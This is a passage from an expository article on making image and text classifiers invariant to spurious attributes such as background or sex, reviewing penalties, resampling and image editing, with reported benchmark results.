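0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.26

which gives p = 0.1, and the classifier can use that figure in Bayes' rule. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, develop a more general form of this idea. They split the probability of a label into a part that is the same everywhere and a part that varies but that unlabelled data reveal.

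### The worst case

The theorem compares invariant classifiers only with one another. To compare them with all classifiers, Veitch and colleagues ask which classifier has the lowest loss in the worst compatible collection. This is generally not the best invariant classifier, but it is if the earlier conditions hold, the link is purely spurious, and every ground that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

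They argue that a classifier that gains from the ground must do so on certain combinations of ground and label. Someone could then assemble a compatible collection from the same grounds with the opposite labels, and the classifier would lose on it. This happens to the ground classifier in the bottom row of the table. If only cows ever stood on grass, nobody could assemble such a collection, and grass would be safe evidence of a cow.

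The worst case may be far worse than anything a classifier will meet. If the ground agrees with the label in at least 85% of pictures in every collection, the ground classifier beats the shape classifier in all of them, even the worst. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, cite earlier proofs that predictors using only causes are best in the worst case when changes can be of any size, but that other predictors can be more accurate when changes are limited.

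Invariance can also reduce accuracy in every collection. Veitch and colleagues give an example with one binary input, like a camera with a single pixel and no flash. The pixel lights up only if a cow is present and it is day. Changing day to night turns a lit pixel off, so a classifier that is invariant to time of day must give lit and unlit pixels the same score. If half of the pictures are of cows, the best such classifier always answers 0.5. But a lit pixel always means a cow, so a classifier that answers 1 for a lit pixel and 0.5 for an unlit one is never worse than the constant, and it is better whenever a cow appears by day.

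Fog, darkness and tall grass all hide the animal to some degree. A classifier strictly invariant to fog would have to ignore, on clear days, everything that fog would conceal. For such attributes, it makes more sense to require that the classifier never give a confident wrong answer when they are present than to require the same answer with and without them.

### Attributes that carry evidence

Where an animal lives is evidence about what it is. Suppose the shape of a blurred animal on a cliff fits a goat and a sheep equally well, and goats in the region stand on cliffs four times as often as sheep. The cliff raises the probability of a goat from 50% to 80%, but a classifier invariant to the cliff has to stay at 50%. Invariance loses little when the picture is sharp. If the shape alone gives a 99% probability of a goat, the cliff raises it only to 99.7%.

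Unlike a photographer's taste for meadows, this link exists because of how goats live, but it is still not universal. It would mislead a classifier on a farm that keeps both animals in the same field. Zuo and Wang study this trade-off in a simulation where an outcome has an observed cause and a hidden one, and a further variable, the proxy, depends on both. In the simulation,

- outcome = hidden cause + observed cause + noise
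- proxy = hidden cause − observed cause + noise

and each cause and noise term has a variance of 1. The proxy does not influence the outcome, so a method that admits only causes would discard it. These are the mean squared errors one can calculate for models fitted to data without any shift:

| Change in the new data | Observed cause only | Observed cause and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
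| Hidden cause rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Proxy gains noise with standard deviation 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The proxy helps most when the hidden cause changes, because no other variable reflects the change. It does harm when its link to the hidden cause weakens. Zuo and Wang found the same pattern with models fitted to a mixture of shifted data. They propose a program that decides whether to use the proxy by examining unlabelled data from the new setting, for example how much the proxy varies. They also prove that this cannot always work, since two changes that require opposite decisions can look identical without labels. The gains were small in one of their two real applications, predicting income from census data.

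Suppose 3% of men and 1% of women have a disease, and a shadow on a scan is ten times as common in patients who have it. A man with the shadow then has a 24% probability of disease, and a woman with it has 9%. A score that is invariant to sex has to give both the same probability, which is 17% if half of the patients are men. It would understate the risk for men with the shadow and overstate it for women with the shadow.

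A hospital can avoid this error without having the image classifier detect sex. It can take the classifier's evidence from the shadow and then combine it with the rate for the patient's recorded sex. Because this is a separate step, doctors can see the adjustment and change it when the rates change. But if men's rate is higher only because doctors test men more often, the adjustment repeats that bias.

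### Who decides what should not matter

Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge, for each use, whether a dependence is spurious. They write that a film's genre may or may not be reasonable to use when predicting the sentiment of a review. Their definition of "purely spurious" is narrower. It describes how the data arose, not what is acceptable, and nobody can check it directly because X* is never observed on its own.

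Other researchers have settled the question in ways that conflict:

- **By causation.** Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, treat background, viewpoint and context as nuisances because they do not cause the label. A hand often holds a ladle, but the hand does not make the object a ladle. By this standard, habitat is a nuisance however reliable it is.
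- **By statistics.** Seo and colleagues have a program pick, for each class, the attribute that carries the most information about it. It found "water" for water birds and "forest" for land birds. The program excludes the class's own name but has no way to tell water from webbed feet. If the feet were easier to see than the water, it could treat them as the bias.
- **By a list with exceptions.** Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, treat the listed attributes that link label and picture as bias by default. The user may exempt those through which the label leaves a reliable trace.
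- **By reliability.** Zuo and Wang keep any variable that improves predictions in the setting at hand.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. Data from several places can show whether goats are always more common on cliffs. But a link can be reliable and still be unacceptable to use. An employer might find that older applicants take more sick leave at every site, and a regulator could still forbid software that marks them down for it. The analyst who builds the software is badly placed to decide that alone, because the applicants bear the consequences. For cows and grass, hardly anyone but the users has a stake, so the analyst's judgement is probably enough.

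### Training with a penalty

An analyst who wants invariance but has no edited pictures can train a classifier to show the sign of invariance in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues minimise

prediction loss + λ × distance between score distributions

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance compares the scores on pictures with and without the attribute. The marginal version compares all the pictures at once, and the conditional version compares only pictures with the same label. Which is right depends on the causal direction, and the wrong choice can be costly.

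Suppose half of the pictures show grass, with cows in 90% of the pictures with grass and 10% of those without. A perfect cow detector answers "cow" nine times as often on grass, so it incurs the marginal penalty. To avoid the penalty entirely, a classifier must answer "cow" equally often with and without grass, which limits its accuracy to 60%. It must then miss cows on grass or report nonexistent cows in pictures without grass, so the penalty makes its answers depend on the ground.

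The experiments with language models show both effects. In the clothing reviews with meaningless suffixes, where the conditional penalty was the right one, 2.8% of predictions still changed after a swap with the marginal penalty at its best, twice as many as with the conditional penalty. The marginal penalty also greatly reduced accuracy. Veitch and colleagues also trained models to predict from a review's text whether the product was tagged "Clothing", then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. Here the marginal penalty made the models more sensitive to the swap than ordinary training did.

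Ordinary models lost accuracy sharply when the link between sentiment and label changed in the test data. In the causal-direction task, predicting helpfulness votes, they fell below chance. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy under this change, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. Too strong a penalty led to a model that gave the same answer to every input. Such a model satisfies any invariance requirement, so an analyst has to report accuracy alongside invariance.

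Even the right penalty can remove too much. Where side views are more common on grass, it would discourage a classifier from using camera angle, which it could safely use.

Kavak and colleagues apply the conditional idea to images. Their penalty, conditional distance correlation, is zero only if the predictions are independent of the attribute among cases with the same label. It also works for several attributes at once and for continuous attributes such as brightness. They trained networks on biased data and tested them on balanced data. The table gives results for two of their six data sets, Waterbirds and FairFace. The FairFace task was to predict the sex recorded for a face, which was linked to skin tone in the training data. Accuracy is averaged over the classes.

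| Training method | Waterbirds | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, biased data | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| Conditional penalty of the kind Veitch and colleagues use | 85.3% | 82.4% |
| CIRCE, another dependence penalty | 89.4% | 82.2% |
| DISCO, two versions | 86.7%, 87.4% | 86.0%, 85.0% |
| Ordinary, unbiased data | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Every penalty here recovers a good part of the loss, and no method is best on both. Kavak and colleagues used an unbiased validation set to choose among the trained networks, which an analyst with only biased data would not have. Their definition of stability also compares distributions of predictions, so it does not rule out changes in the predictions for individual pictures that cancel out.

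They tested that more directly on drawings of simple shapes, which they could redraw with the shape in a different position. The ordinary network's predictions of a shape's size changed a great deal when the shape moved. A penalty on both horizontal and vertical position nearly eliminated these changes. A penalty on only one of them reduced the network's sensitivity to both but left some sensitivity to each, so an attribute that nobody recorded can still influence the predictions.

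Kavak and colleagues did not compare their method with resampling, which simply changes how often each kind of example appears in training. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* made that comparison on text and got a less favourable result for penalties. The task was to find drug use or predict death from clinical notes, or to detect hate speech, in data where the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other. The test data reversed this ratio. The measure was accuracy in the worst group, averaged over the three data sets:

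- Ordinary training reached 57%.
- Discarding examples until source and label were unrelated reached 65%, and repeating examples to the same end reached 64%.
- Methods that train for invariance mostly reached 56% to 59%. These included an adversarial method that takes the label into account (56%) and one that does not (57%).

The pattern was similar when the attribute was the patient's sex, the race mentioned in a comment or the genre of a text. A penalty should therefore have to outperform resampling. Neither approach can work if the training data contain no exceptions to the correlation. If every cow stands on grass and no other animal does, there is nothing to resample and there are no two groups for the penalty to compare.

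### Training on edited pictures

An image editor can supply the missing exceptions. Mao and colleagues did this in 2020 with BigGAN, which generates images of a requested class. They found directions in its internal representation that change the viewpoint or the background, and moved along them by random amounts, drawn the same way for every class, so the changes carried no information about the label.

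They then tested networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that breaks the usual links between objects and their settings. A large network scored 39.4% when trained with the altered pictures and 37.4% without them, with the same ordinary augmentation (random crops, rotations and colour changes) in both cases. The paper's headline gain of over 9 points compares the 39.4% with the score of a network trained with less augmentation. Adding unsteered BigGAN pictures gave 36.4%, which fits the argument that an unsteered generator reproduces the links in its training data. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures also rose by one point.

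Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. It bounds the causal effect of an image on its label within an interval of width 1 − P(x | z), where x is the image and z is the alteration, and shows that better alterations narrow the interval. But any particular image is very improbable. The best value they report for log P(x | z) is −5.16, a probability of at most 0.006, so the interval still covers more than 99% of the possible range.

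Image editors in 2026 can work directly from the training photographs. Seo and colleagues tested the hardest case, in which the class and the bias attribute are linked in every training photograph. They edited each photograph twice, once to change the bias attribute (moving a land bird from forest to water) and once to change the class (turning the land bird into a water bird in the same forest). They scored the classifiers separately on usual pictures, which follow the link, and unusual ones, which don't. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of unusual pictures above which training with the edits gives higher overall accuracy.

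| Data set and bias | Unusual pictures, ordinary → edited | Usual pictures, ordinary → edited | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 0.6% → 91.3% | 100.0% → 96.6% | 3.6% |
| Age of faces, gender | 38.0% → 62.5% | 99.3% → 98.9% | 1.6% |
| Dogs and cats, fur brightness | 20.0% → 59.0% | 97.3% → 96.9% | 1.0% |
| Waterbirds, background | 21.7% → 58.3% | 95.1% → 91.5% | 9.0% |

The edits reduce accuracy on usual pictures only slightly, so they are worth using unless unusual pictures are rare. The classifiers are still far from invariant. On Waterbirds, accuracy on unusual pictures is 58%, which is not much better than guessing between two classes and is still 33 points below accuracy on usual pictures.

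Most of the improvement remained when Seo and colleagues cut the combined set of dogs and cats back to the size of the original set. Average accuracy over the two kinds of picture was then 73.1%, compared with 78.0% for the full combined set and 58.7% for the original. With pictures generated from captions instead of edited from photographs, accuracy was only 61.8%, probably because a caption leaves out details such as pose and camera angle.

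An analyst who has edited pairs can also penalise any difference between the two predictions, as Dash and colleagues did for the "attractive" classifier. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) ties this kind of penalty to a causal graph. If age makes fluid around the lungs more likely, an edit that removes the fluid should leave the predicted age unchanged, so training penalises any change in it. An edit that changes the age should change the prediction for fluid, so training compares that prediction with the value from the causal model.

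Edited training pictures can introduce a new shortcut. If the only cows on sand are edited and all the other animals on sand are in untouched photographs, the editor's traces predict "cow". Editing pictures of every class, as Seo and colleagues do, reduces that risk, but the classifier may still become invariant only to this editor's sand. Qu and Xie's training on pasted objects, for example, barely helped with generated pictures. An audit should therefore use a different editor from the one used for training, along with real photographs of cows on sand.
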